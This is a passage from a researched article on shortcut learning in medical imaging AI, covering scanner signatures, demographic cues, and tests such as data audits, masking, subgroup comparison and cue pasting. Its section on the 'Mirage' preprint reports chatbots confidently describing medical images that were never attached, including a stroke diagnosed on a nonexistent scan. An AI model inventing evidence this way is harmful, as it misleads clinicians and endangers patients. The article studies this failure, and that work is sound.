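To test whether a network could use these differences in images of people, the researchers used calf images of 295 people, made on two of the machines. About half had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs, and the rest were healthy volunteers. The researchers first corrected the images for known faults, which removed much of the visible difference. A network still identified the machine perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. Given a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, it scored 0.98 with all six wavelengths of light and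 0.74 with only one.

The corrected images therefore still contained a readable signature. To find out when a diagnosis would rely on it, Bender and colleagues trained networks to detect the artery disease on different selections of the images. They described the link between machine and disease by a coefficient, φ. If both machines supply the same number of images and half of all the people are ill,

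|φ| = the difference between the shares of ill people on the two machines.

A value of 0 means both machines imaged the same share of ill people. At 0.5, the shares are 75% and 25%. At 1, one machine imaged only ill people and the other only healthy people.

The network trained with no link performed about equally well however the researchers combined machines and patients in the test. The network trained at 0.5 did well when the test had the same link or a stronger one in the same direction. Its AUROC fell steadily as the researchers weakened and then reversed the link in the test. It tended to classify people as ill if their image came from the first machine and as healthy if it came from the second. This bias was already clear at 0.25, when the shares were only 62.5% and 37.5%. At 1, the predictions depended entirely on the machine.

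This design separates detecting a machine's signature from relying on it particularly well. The machine was identifiable throughout, and traces of its identity remained in the early layers even of the network trained without a link between machine and disease. The diagnosis became biased only when the training data contained that link. The pneumonia experiment with artificial disease rates supports the same conclusion for ordinary X-rays, and the marker swaps in the COVID-19 study show reliance on one particular cue. The matched hip X-rays show that a model depended on some combination of patient and hospital details. The accuracy figures for identifying a knee clinic or a tissue laboratory show only what a network can detect.

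All of these experiments tested research models, so they do not show how often products in clinical use make the same mistake. The photoacoustic result comes from two slightly different versions of a machine, only one of which had European approval, so identical machines might be harder to tell apart. The artery disease was also hard to detect, with an AUROC of about 0.77, which probably made the network more likely to rely on the machine's signature.

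Even a study with a single machine can have this problem, because the machine changes as sensors wear out and the manufacturer updates its software. If researchers image all the healthy volunteers in spring and all the patients in autumn, and a sensor fails in summer, a model could tell the two groups apart by the sensor's effect on the images. Bender and colleagues warn about such sequential recruitment. Alternating between patients and volunteers would prevent the problem with little extra effort, but only if the researchers plan it before they collect the data.

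## When does a real feature of the patient count as a shortcut?

Age, sex and other illnesses are harder to judge as cues than a lead letter or a broken sensor. Breast cancer is much more common in women than in men, and a doctor who ignored that would make worse diagnoses. But a model meant to find a tumour in an image could also score well by recognising which patients are likely to have one, and it would then tend to miss breast cancer in men.

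### What networks can read about a patient

Yune, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Human Perception*, trained a network to tell a person's sex from an X-ray of the left hand. Software first removed markers and everything else outside the hand. The patients were between 5 and 70 years old, with a median age of 12. The network was right for 95.9% of 1,531 test images, and its accuracy did not differ significantly between age groups.

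Two radiologists tried the same task on 50 of the images and got 58% and 46% right, about the same as guessing. The comparison favors the network because the researchers chose images that it had classified correctly with complete confidence. Still, the radiologists could not see what the network was using. After studying heatmaps for other patients, they took the test again and scored 58% and 42%.

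Sex is legitimate information for estimating bone age because girls' bones mature earlier than boys', so the same X-ray can indicate a different bone age for a girl than for a boy. A model that inferred sex from the hand would be using information doctors also use, though its inference might be less reliable for some of the children who need the test. Yune and colleagues also tried their network on 44 people who were transgender or had a condition affecting sexual development, such as Turner syndrome, and it predicted sex correctly for only 34 of them.

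Race is a more surprising case because radiologists generally believe they cannot see it in an image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social category rather than a biological one. The networks achieved an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and they still performed well in external validation.

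They then tested simpler explanations. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55. Models given age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65, whereas the image networks scored above 0.95. The networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of a chest X-ray as with the whole image. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment could still predict race, so differences between hospitals or machines do not easily explain the result.

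Heart ultrasound gave different results. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict demographics from Stanford videos and tested them on videos from a Los Angeles hospital. The AUROC was 0.85 for sex but only 0.63 to 0.71 for race. The team then changed the training data so that White patients were more often men, or more often in one age group, than other patients. As the imbalance grew, the AUROC for race rose from near chance to about 0.85, roughly what the network achieved for sex or age alone. If every White patient is a man and every other patient is a woman, predicting race is the same task as predicting sex.

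These results show that a network can appear to detect one attribute when it is actually detecting another. They don't refute the findings on X-rays, which come from a different kind of image. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of features, including some they did not measure, could partly explain their own result.

### Why readable does not mean used

A Harvard Medical School team tested four models that diagnose cancer from tissue slides and found that accuracy differed by race, sex or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. According to SciTechDaily's *What AI Learned From Cancer Slides Shocked Researchers*, the senior author, Kun-Hsing Yu, attributes these differences to the models extracting demographic information and relying on patterns associated with it.

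That may be right, but a readable attribute and unequal scores don't establish it. The scores may differ because the training data include too few patients from one group, because the disease looks different in that group, or because its labels are less accurate. As with a scanner's signature, a network may also encode an attribute without using it. For example, it might pick up traces of age while learning the shape of the ribs and heart.

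Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, devised a test to tell the two possibilities apart. They change how strongly a model encodes an attribute and check whether the model's fairness changes too. Their main example was age in networks that detect effusion (fluid around the lungs) in the NIH chest X-rays.

They first measured how much each network encoded age. They froze a network trained to detect effusion and attached a probe that estimated age from its second-to-last layer. The probe's mean absolute error was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the average age and 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age. The effusion network had therefore picked up some information about age without being trained to.

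Next came fairness. The researchers fitted one curve to show how the chance of detecting a real effusion changed with age, and another for the chance of a false alarm. Their measure of unfairness, called separation, is the average steepness of the two curves:

s = (|b₁| + |b₂|) ÷ 2,

where b₁ and b₂ are the age coefficients of the two logistic regressions. Over a gap of Δa years, performance changes by a factor of about e^(s × Δa). A separation of 0.01 therefore means a change of about 10.5% per decade of life (strictly, a change in the odds). A value of zero means that neither rate rises or falls steadily with age.

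To vary how strongly the networks encoded age, they trained new ones with two outputs, one for effusion and one for age, that shared the same internal features. A setting controlled how the age output influenced those features during training. Positive values pushed the network to encode age more strongly, and negative values pushed it to discard age. They trained networks from five random starting points at each of 25 settings, for a total of 125.

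Finally, Brown and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the networks' error in predicting age and their separation. A larger age error means weaker encoding, so a negative correlation means that networks encoding age more strongly treated age groups less equally. They take such a correlation, if significant, as the sign of a shortcut. They repeated the test after removing some patients to strengthen or balance the link between age and effusion, and applied it to a network that diagnoses skin conditions.

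| Condition and training data | Difference in average age between patients with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, stronger link to age | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced for age | about zero | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

A network can encode a patient's age without using it to make predictions, so measuring how well it encodes age does not show whether it relies on age. The best evidence for this comes from networks that encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age in those trained on the balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on the data with the stronger link.

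The researchers also tested whether networks that detect an enlarged heart in the CheXpert images rely on race. Networks that encoded race more strongly were less fair, with a correlation of 0.47. (The correlation is positive here because they measured encoding by AUROC, which rises as encoding gets stronger.) Some of the fairer networks detected enlarged hearts as well as the original did, so relying on race seems to have brought no benefit.

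The result for acne was surprising. Patients with acne were much younger than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and it missed more cases in older patients, yet changing the age encoding had no significant effect on fairness. Brown and colleagues concluded that shortcut learning was probably not the main cause. The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears, because the correlation of −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they counted as a shortcut for effusion. The p-values also depend on how many networks the researchers train, so training more might have made the acne result significant.

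The test shows whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does. It requires records of the patients' attributes and the ability to retrain the model many times, so a hospital that has bought a finished product can't run it.

### A narrower definition of a shortcut

Brown and colleagues count the effect of a patient attribute as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. This leaves room for legitimate uses of age or sex. The definition also depends on a value judgment, because the user has to decide how much improvement is considerable.

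In the effusion data with the stronger link to age, networks had an AUROC of 0.901, compared with 0.882 on the original data. Weakening the age encoding roughly halved the unfairness and slightly reduced performance. Whether a developer calls the use of age justified or a shortcut might depend on whether they care more about the average score or about young patients with effusion. The enlarged-heart result is less debatable because the fairer networks performed just as well.

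The narrower definition suits age and sex but not every cue. If a lead letter misled a model equally often in every group of children, it would not affect fairness between the groups, but it would still be a shortcut in the usual sense. Brown and colleagues suggest a stricter approach for race, in which any use of an attribute with no known link to the disease is likely to be a shortcut.

### Predicting a mutation from what accompanies it

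The same dispute arises over features of a tumour. Some cancer treatments depend on a biomarker, a molecular property such as a gene mutation, which laboratories normally test for directly. Many research groups have tried to predict biomarkers from ordinary stained slides instead, which would be faster and cheaper. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) examines whether these models detect the biomarker itself or other features that tend to occur with it.

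The study, led by the University of Warwick, covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. The researchers first measured which biomarkers tended to occur together and which to exclude each other. They then checked how well several kinds of model predicted one biomarker among patients with the same status for another, or with the same tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal a tumour looks under the microscope.

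In colorectal cancer, tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA, often also have a mutation in the BRAF gene. Models trained to predict either property did substantially worse once researchers grouped patients by the other, so a model could get a good overall score for BRAF partly by recognising MSI. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts' to Identify Cancer* reports the researchers' warning that confusing the two could lead to the wrong treatment. MSI makes a tumour more likely to respond to certain immunotherapies, whereas doctors treat the BRAF mutation with drugs that block the pathway it activates.

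Tumour grade alone also performed nearly as well as the models on certain tasks. The University of Warwick's press release, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, gives "accuracy scores" of just over 80% for the models and around 75% for grade. These are probably AUROCs of just over 0.80 and about 0.75 rather than percentages of tumours classified correctly, although the press release does not confirm this. Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* (2026), which contains the reviewers' comments and the researchers' replies, states that the study reports AUROC.

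### Why the score falls within a single grade

Suppose 75 of 100 tumours with a mutation are high-grade, but only 25 of 100 tumours without it are. A model uses only grade and gives every high-grade tumour the same high score.

| Comparison | Tumours with the mutation | Tumours without it | AUROC of the grade rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tumours | 100 | 100 | 0.75 |
| High-grade only | 75 | 25 | 0.50 |
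| Low-grade only | 25 | 75 | 0.50 |

As in the pneumonia test that mixed two hospitals, the rule's advantage comes from pairs with one tumour from each grade. Within a grade, every tumour has the same score, so the rule does no better than chance.

The real models' performance fell but stayed above chance. In breast cancer, the AUROC for predicting mutations in the TP53 gene fell from 0.84 across all grades to about 0.73 when the researchers trained and tested separate models within each grade. Part of that fall could reflect the smaller number of slides available to train each model.

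If the mutation itself helps to make a tumour high-grade, then a high grade is real evidence of the mutation, and comparing tumours of the same grade removes some of that evidence along with the shortcut. A fall in performance within grades shows that the model depends on differences between grades, but not that it is wrong to use them.

Testing on a second collection where grade and the mutation are related differently gives better evidence about whether the rule is safe to use elsewhere. For endometrial cancer, Dawood and colleagues trained models on The Cancer Genome Atlas and tested them on another public collection, CPTAC. The models in the table used features from TITAN, a large network that its developers had trained on 330,000 slides with their pathology reports.

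| Model predicting TP53 mutation | Atlas, all grades | Atlas, high-grade | CPTAC, all grades | CPTAC, high-grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts one biomarker | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Predicts several together | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Predicting several biomarkers together helped but did not solve the problem. A different TP53 model scored 0.70 on high-grade tumours in the atlas but 0.36 on those in CPTAC. The researchers attribute this to TP53 mutations being more frequent in high-grade tumours in the atlas but less frequent in those in CPTAC. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a difference between grades does not affect how the model ranks tumours that are all high-grade. The model may have relied on finer differences in how aggressive the tumours looked, on another mutation or on how the laboratories prepared the slides. There may also have been so few cases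 that chance affected the scores.

### Any stable predictor, or evidence of the finding itself?

One view is that a model should use whatever predicts the answer, as long as it keeps working. Doctors often use a patient's age or sex this way, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that removing such information can make a model worse. Most patients care more about whether a result is right than how the software reached it. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a review of 110 studies, concludes that ordinary slides contain molecular information that models can extract.

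Panakeia (2026), a company that sells such software, reports testing its MSI program on slides from 1,243 patients with colorectal cancer at three UK institutions, which differed in their patients, tissue preparation and scanners. The program returned a result for 86.55% of cases and agreed with the laboratory test in 93.83% of these. If the program performs as well elsewhere, one could argue that it hardly matters whether it detects MSI itself or something that accompanies it.

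The opposing view is that nobody can know in advance that a link will hold. Results from three hospitals may agree because MSI and the features that usually accompany it occur together at all three. Patients with one feature but not the other lose out, and they may be too few to lower the average much. Kim Branson of the drug company GSK, a co-author of the Warwick study, argues that a model has to add something to the grade a pathologist already provides, or it has only automated a shortcut. One of the study's reviewers also objected that an oncologist has little reason to accept a prediction that is 90% accurate when a standard laboratory test can give a direct answer.

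### How intended use decides

Both views are reasonable, but they suit different uses, as Panakeia's figures show. The software correctly identified 92.54% of the tumours with MSI and 94.02% of those without it. Together with the overall agreement, these percentages imply that about 13% of the tumours had MSI. For 1,000 patients who receive a result, these rates give roughly the following numbers.

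| | Tumour has MSI | Tumour does not have MSI |
|---|---|---|
| Software reports MSI | 118 | 52 |
| Software reports no MSI | 10 | 820 |

If doctors chose treatment from the model's result alone, 52 of the 170 patients with a positive result, or 31%, might receive immunotherapy because of a false positive. To guide treatment, the model must distinguish MSI from features that call for other drugs, and it must stay accurate in patients who have MSI without those features or those features without MSI.

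If the software only selected patients for laboratory testing, the laboratory would test 170 tumours instead of 1,000 and correct all 52 false positives. A model that relied partly on features that usually accompany MSI could then be acceptable. It would still miss 10 patients, and if most of them had tumours without those features, it would consistently miss the same kind of patient. That may be tolerable where many patients never get the laboratory test, because the software could find some whom doctors would otherwise overlook. It is harder to accept where every patient already gets the test, because the misses would be new. Dawood and colleagues accept cautious use of the software for triage, but not as a replacement for molecular testing.

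Whether age counts as a shortcut similarly depends on the model's intended use. A model that helps decide whom to invite for screening should use age if age predicts the disease, because its purpose is to find people who are likely to become ill. A model that marks effusions on an X-ray is meant to detect whether the patient has fluid around the lungs now. If it lowers its score because the patient is 25, the radiologist may count the patient's youth twice, as a doctor could count a fall twice with the hip fracture model.

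## Which tests show that a model relies on a shortcut?

Researchers can look for shortcuts without examining the inside of a model. They can audit the data before training, hide or change part of an image, or compare the model's results in different groups of patients. An audit can show that a shortcut was available, but only an experiment on the model can show that the model uses it.

### Auditing the data

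Drenkow and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), developed G-AUDIT, an audit that researchers can run before training a diagnostic model. It ranks every recorded attribute of a dataset by utility and detectability, the two conditions for a shortcut. Utility is the mutual information MI(A; Y) between an attribute A and the label Y, so researchers can calculate it from the recorded attributes and labels alone. To measure detectability, they also need the images. They split the dataset into several parts, train a network to predict the attribute from the images in all but one part, and apply it to the part left out. They repeat this until every image has a prediction, Â, from a network that did not train on it.

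The calculation also has to correct for the diagnosis. In the earlier version of the method, Pavlak and colleagues used the conditional mutual information

CMI(Â; A | Y) = H(Â | Y) − H(Â | A, Y).

The first term is the uncertainty about the network's prediction given the diagnosis, and the second is the uncertainty given both the diagnosis and the true attribute. If the attribute does not affect the image, the two terms are equal and the result is zero. G-AUDIT makes the same correction by training a separate network for each diagnosis and calculating MI(A; Â). Both versions adjust for chance so that attributes with different numbers of categories can be compared.

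This correction is right when the disease affects how the image looks. When the label depends on the data, as when people label a medical record by judging its wording, holding the label fixed can create a false link, so G-AUDIT leaves the correction out.

Pavlak and colleagues checked their ranking on skin images with planted artefacts. Among artefacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to reduce AUROC more when the researchers reversed the link in the test (rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80). Their visibility test missed 4 of 36 combinations of artefact and imbalance, all involving light image compression, which had almost no effect on the diagnostic networks.

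An attribute with low utility may still bias a model. The highest-ranked attributes of the ISIC 2019 skin images, such as the year of collection, had a utility of about 0.05. In a balanced collection, a yes-or-no cue with a utility of 0.05 bits would appear on about 63% of the malignant images and 37% of the benign ones. The photoacoustic networks already gave biased diagnoses at almost the same imbalance between machines.

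Drenkow and colleagues also estimated how much performance a model could lose by relying on an attribute with a given utility. They added an obvious mark to the images, set its utility, and trained diagnostic networks on them. They then tested the networks once with the same link between mark and malignancy and once with the link reversed. When the mark's utility matched that of the highest-ranked ISIC attributes, reversing the link lowered the AUROC by about 0.2. This is an approximate upper limit, because a network can detect the added mark perfectly and the reversed link is a worst case.

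The ranking of possible shortcuts depends on the image collection. Pavlak and colleagues audited HAM10000, an older set of 10,015 skin images from two sites, and ranked the source of the image as the greatest concern, followed by skin colour, rulers and ink. In ISIC 2019, skin colour had no utility. Researchers therefore have to repeat the audit for each collection and recalculate the ranking for each new diagnosis.

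Someone with medical knowledge has to decide whether a high-ranking attribute is legitimate evidence, because the rank does not show that using it would be wrong. A low rank is reassuring only about attributes that someone recorded. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that G-AUDIT would find chest drains automatically, but the audit needs a list of which images show a drain, and a radiologist had to make that list for the NIH images. Low detectability can also mean that the network predicting the attribute was too weak or had too few examples.

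### Covering the suspected cue

If researchers suspect that a model relies on a cue, they can cover the cue and see whether performance changes. Paul Yi of the University of Maryland and his collaborators did this for the printed or lead markers that show the side of the body or identify the radiographer, using 40,561 X-rays of arms and hands from MURA, a Stanford collection. They trained three networks of the same design to distinguish normal from abnormal X-rays, each on a different version of the images, as Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes.

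| What the network received | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original X-rays | 0.844 |
| X-rays with the markers under a black box | 0.857 |
| The markers alone | 0.638 |

The third network was given no images of bone, so its score of 0.638 shows that the markers carried information about the diagnosis. A radiographer's initials could carry such information if, for example, that person mostly worked in a clinic for injured patients. The score does not show whether the first network used this information, so the researchers relied on heatmaps, which emphasised the markers in 89% of 500 test images.

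Covering the markers improved the AUROC by 0.013, a small but statistically significant gain, even though the markers were informative. The markers may have kept the first network from learning more about the bones. The comparison shows that a network can do well without the markers. As with the knee X-rays, it does not measure how much the first network depended on them, because the second network may have learned to use other cues.

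To measure how much the first network depended on the markers, researchers would have to cover them with black boxes in the test images and rerun the network without retraining it. Performance could fall because the markers were hidden or because the network had never seen a black box. Placing boxes of the same size over empty background would show how much of the fall came from the boxes themselves.

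A box can also reveal the shape and position of the marker it covers. If one clinic used long markers at the top of the film and another used short ones at the side, the boxes would still indicate the clinic. Training a fourth network on images with everything but the boxes blanked out would test for this.

Yi advises developers to record such markers when they assemble a dataset and to consider covering them during training, according to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning for extremity radiographs confounded by labels* (2021). They can do this only for cues they already suspect.

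### Covering the medical evidence

Researchers who do not know which cue to suspect can cover the part of the image a doctor would examine. If a network still makes good diagnoses, it must be using something else. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, labelled for five conditions. Networks were trained on five versions of the images: complete, with the lungs blacked out along their outline, with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out, with only the outlined lungs left, and with only the rectangle left.

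The networks trained and tested on images without the rectangle still performed well, with their lowest AUROC being 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-rays scored 0.60 for pneumonia, so those three details do not account for the result. The image around the lungs must contain other information correlated with the diagnosis.

Some of that information may be medical, because blacking out only the lungs leaves the heart visible, and an enlarged heart was one of the five conditions. Fluid around the lungs can also extend past their outline. To find out how much a doctor could still see, the researchers showed a radiology resident 75 images, 15 from each version. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two of them, one of which was an enlarged heart.

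This makes it unlikely that the networks relied mainly on signs that doctors use, but only one resident was tested. The resident also found the complete images difficult, partly because nothing showed whether the X-rays had entered from the front or the back. And a sign that a person fails to see may still be present, like the signs of sex that networks detect in hand X-rays.

The networks trained on complete images did better on X-rays with the lungs removed than on X-rays showing only the lungs. For fluid, pneumonia and partly collapsed lungs, they performed near or below chance on the lung-only images. This strongly suggests shortcuts, but some of the difference may arise because the networks handle unfamiliar images poorly. An X-ray without lungs looks more like a complete X-ray than two isolated lungs on a black background do.

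Sourget and colleagues also expected networks trained on images with the lungs blacked out to fail at another hospital, because shortcuts are often specific to one hospital. These networks scored only 0.51 to 0.63 on complete NIH images, but networks trained on the lungs alone did little better, at 0.51 to 0.67. Both groups had trained on partly black images and were tested on complete ones, so the test cannot show whether the low scores came from losing a shortcut or from the unfamiliar kind of image.

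The researchers repeated the masking experiment with 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, labelled for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors look for it at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. They compare the size of the disc with that of the cup, the pale hollow at its centre. The table gives results for networks trained and tested on the same version of the images.

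| Part of the eye image left visible | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, cut along its outline | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

These results are roughly what we would expect from a network that uses the disc properly, but the network trained on the outlined disc had apparently learned that a large disc means glaucoma, although disc size alone is not a sign of the disease. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images only, this network's AUROC rose to 1.0. Covering the rest of the image could not reveal this shortcut, because the misleading property was in the same place as the medical evidence.

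### Taking the image away

Chatbots that accept images allow a more drastic test, which is to ask about a scan without attaching it. In the Stanford preprint *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call an answer a "mirage" if it describes the missing image without any sign of doubt. They wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows, and sent them without images to models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When given a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models described the missing image in 90% to 100% of cases.

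Some of these answers would be dangerous in a hospital. Gemini-3-Pro reported a large stroke on a nonexistent brain scan. The researchers asked it for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of missing medical image, and its most common answers included heart attacks, melanomas and other cancers. The request said that one image was attached, as software might after a failed upload. In the companies' chat interfaces, the models noticed a missing image more often, but when the request mentioned an attachment, they again described images that weren't there.

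An invented description does not by itself show how a model answers when it has the image. Asadi and colleagues therefore ran standard tests of image understanding with and without the images. They define the mirage score as

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%.

The average across four models and six benchmarks was 70% to 80%, and scores tended to be higher on the medical benchmarks. The table covers three of the models on the benchmarks MicroVQA (1,042 questions about microscope images) and MedXpertQA-MM (2,000 medical questions). The middle column comes from the preprint's counts of correct answers. The last column gives accuracy after the researchers removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without its image.

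| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | With images, remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |

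Random guessing among five options would give 20%, so all the models found useful information in the questions or recalled it from training. The preprint also claims that every model scored more points without images than it gained by seeing them. The counts for Gemini-3-Pro contradict this, since it scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them. The counts may come from a separate run.

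The mirage score needs to be corrected for chance. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scored 80% with images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of about 63%, even though it had learned nothing from the text.

Lucky guesses also cause some questions to be removed. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). The procedure would then discard nearly half of a benchmark even if none of its questions could be answered without images. It actually discarded 77% of MicroVQA and 74% of MedXpertQA-MM, so luck explains only part of the removals.

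The low scores in the last column do not directly measure visual ability either, because the cleaning removed every question that any model got right without the image. A model that ignored the images and always repeated its earlier answers would score zero on the remaining questions, which may be why GPT-5.1 could fall below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues recommend using these scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

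They then trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On questions it had not seen, it outperformed every large model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that the wording of the questions and answer options is an informative cue, just as the network that received only the markers in the arm study showed that the markers were informative. It does not show that the larger models used this wording when they had the images.

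The wording of the prompt also affects the results. GPT-5.1 did worse on most question categories when researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. Benchmark designers often use that kind of instruction to find questions that need no image, so they may have missed many of these questions. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works differently when it assumes an image is present, but they acknowledge they did not observe the mechanism.

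If a model performs well without an image, its benchmark score therefore does not prove visual understanding, but the model may still use images when it has them. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a later paper that also compares answers with and without the image, treats the comparison only as an indirect sign, because the output alone does not show whether a model used the image. A model that gives the same answer both times may have ignored the image, or the image may have confirmed what the question already suggested.

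How much the image contributes to a model's accuracy varies widely. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that for 46.1% of questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. Adding the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points across ten domains, so a hospital would need the figure for its own kind of scan. It could also replace the scan in each question with another patient's. A model that still gave the original patient's diagnosis would not be reading the scan.

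### Comparing subgroups

In a subgroup test, researchers record which images have the suspected cue and measure the model's performance separately with and without it, without altering the images. In the example below, 100 patients have a disease and 100 do not. Of the ill patients, 90 have had treatment that is visible in the image and 10 have not. For simplicity, the model gives one of three scores.

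| Patients | High score | Medium score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill and treated (90) | 81 | 9 | 0 |
| Ill and untreated (10) | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Healthy (100) | 5 | 25 | 70 |

To calculate the AUROC, we compare every ill patient with every healthy one and count a tie as half. An ill patient with a high score beats 95 of the healthy patients and ties with 5, which gives 0.975. A medium score gives 0.825 and a low score 0.35. The results are

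treated: 0.9 × 0.975 + 0.1 × 0.825 = 0.96;

untreated: 0.4 × 0.825 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.54;

all ill patients: 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.918.

The model hardly does better than chance on untreated patients, although its overall AUROC of 0.92 would look good in most publications. If a hospital raised an alarm only at a high score, it would find 81% of the ill patients with 5% false alarms, but miss all ten who had not been treated.

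The example also shows why a subgroup test should include the alarm threshold. A hospital normally uses one threshold for everybody, and a group whose scores are all a little lower will have more missed cases even if its AUROC is as good as any other. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a review, describes how Glocker and colleagues handled this with networks trained on the CheXpert X-rays. They set each network's threshold to give 20% false alarms across all patients, then calculated for each group

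J = share of ill patients found − share of healthy patients with a false alarm.

J is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that raises alarms at random. For fluid around the lungs, J was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the average across groups. For the label "no finding", it was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women. In the invented example, J is 0.76 for all patients, 0.85 for treated patients and −0.05 for untreated patients.

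A performance gap between groups shows which patients are at risk from the model's errors, whatever the cause. It is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because the groups may differ in more than the cue. Patients with chest drains, for example, may differ from those without them in other ways. Brown and colleagues' retraining test addresses a similar problem for age and race.

Researchers can learn more from the same records by also dividing the healthy patients by whether they have the cue. A model that follows the cue should do worst when it has to rank ill patients without the cue above healthy patients with it. Finding enough of these patients is difficult. A model that misses the illness in all of ten untreated patients could still detect it in about a quarter of such patients in the long run. If every patient has the cue, researchers have no second group to compare.

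### Pasting the cue into matched images

The most direct test changes only the cue. Researchers take an image without the cue, paste the cue into a copy, and run the model on both. Because both images show the same patient, differences in age, severity or hospital cannot explain a change in the score. The test also works on a finished product because it doesn't require the training data or retraining.

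As with the poisoned hand X-rays, the pasted object can disturb a model in other ways, so researchers need a third copy with a neutral patch of the same size in the same place. The effect of the cue is then

effect = average of (score with the cue − score with the neutral patch).

Suppose a model's average score for pneumonia is 0.30 on the original images, 0.34 with a plain grey square added, and 0.55 with a hospital's marker added instead. The marker itself accounts for 0.21 of the 0.25 increase, and the other 0.04 comes from covering part of the image or from adding an unfamiliar object.

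A clear effect proves that the model responds to the object. To tell a shortcut from fragility, researchers still need to know how the object was correlated with the diagnosis in the training data. Companies rarely publish their training images, so outsiders testing a product may be unable to tell which one they have found, though both can be equally harmful to patients.

Researchers should paste the cue into images of both ill and healthy patients. A model may already give most ill patients a score close to the maximum, so the cue can raise those scores only slightly. Testing only images of ill patients would then make the cue look harmless.

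If the scores do not change, the model may still respond to another version of the cue. A marker copied from one hospital may look different from those in the training data, and the model may not recognize a drain pasted at the wrong angle. The model may also respond only when several cues appear together, such as a marker and the blur of a portable machine.

Researchers cannot cut a scanner's signature out of one image and paste it into another, and adding artificial noise reproduces only part of it. Pavlak and colleagues could add compression and noise because they had designed these artefacts themselves. For a real machine, the closest equivalent is to scan the same person on two machines within a short time. This is reasonable for ultrasound or photoacoustic imaging but harder to justify for X-rays because of the extra radiation.

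## What can heatmaps and internal features reveal?

Researchers must suspect a cue before they can paste it into an image or divide patients by it. Heatmaps and a network's internal features can help them find possible cues. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) note that hospital teams and outside reviewers increasingly inspect heatmaps before a chest X-ray model goes into use, but warn that a plausible heatmap can accompany a wrong prediction.

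### How a heatmap assigns credit

The simplest heatmaps use gradients. For every pixel, the software calculates how much the model's score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Multiplying this gradient by the pixel's value gives an estimate of how much the pixel contributed to the score. Suppose a model has only two pixels and calculates

score = 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9.

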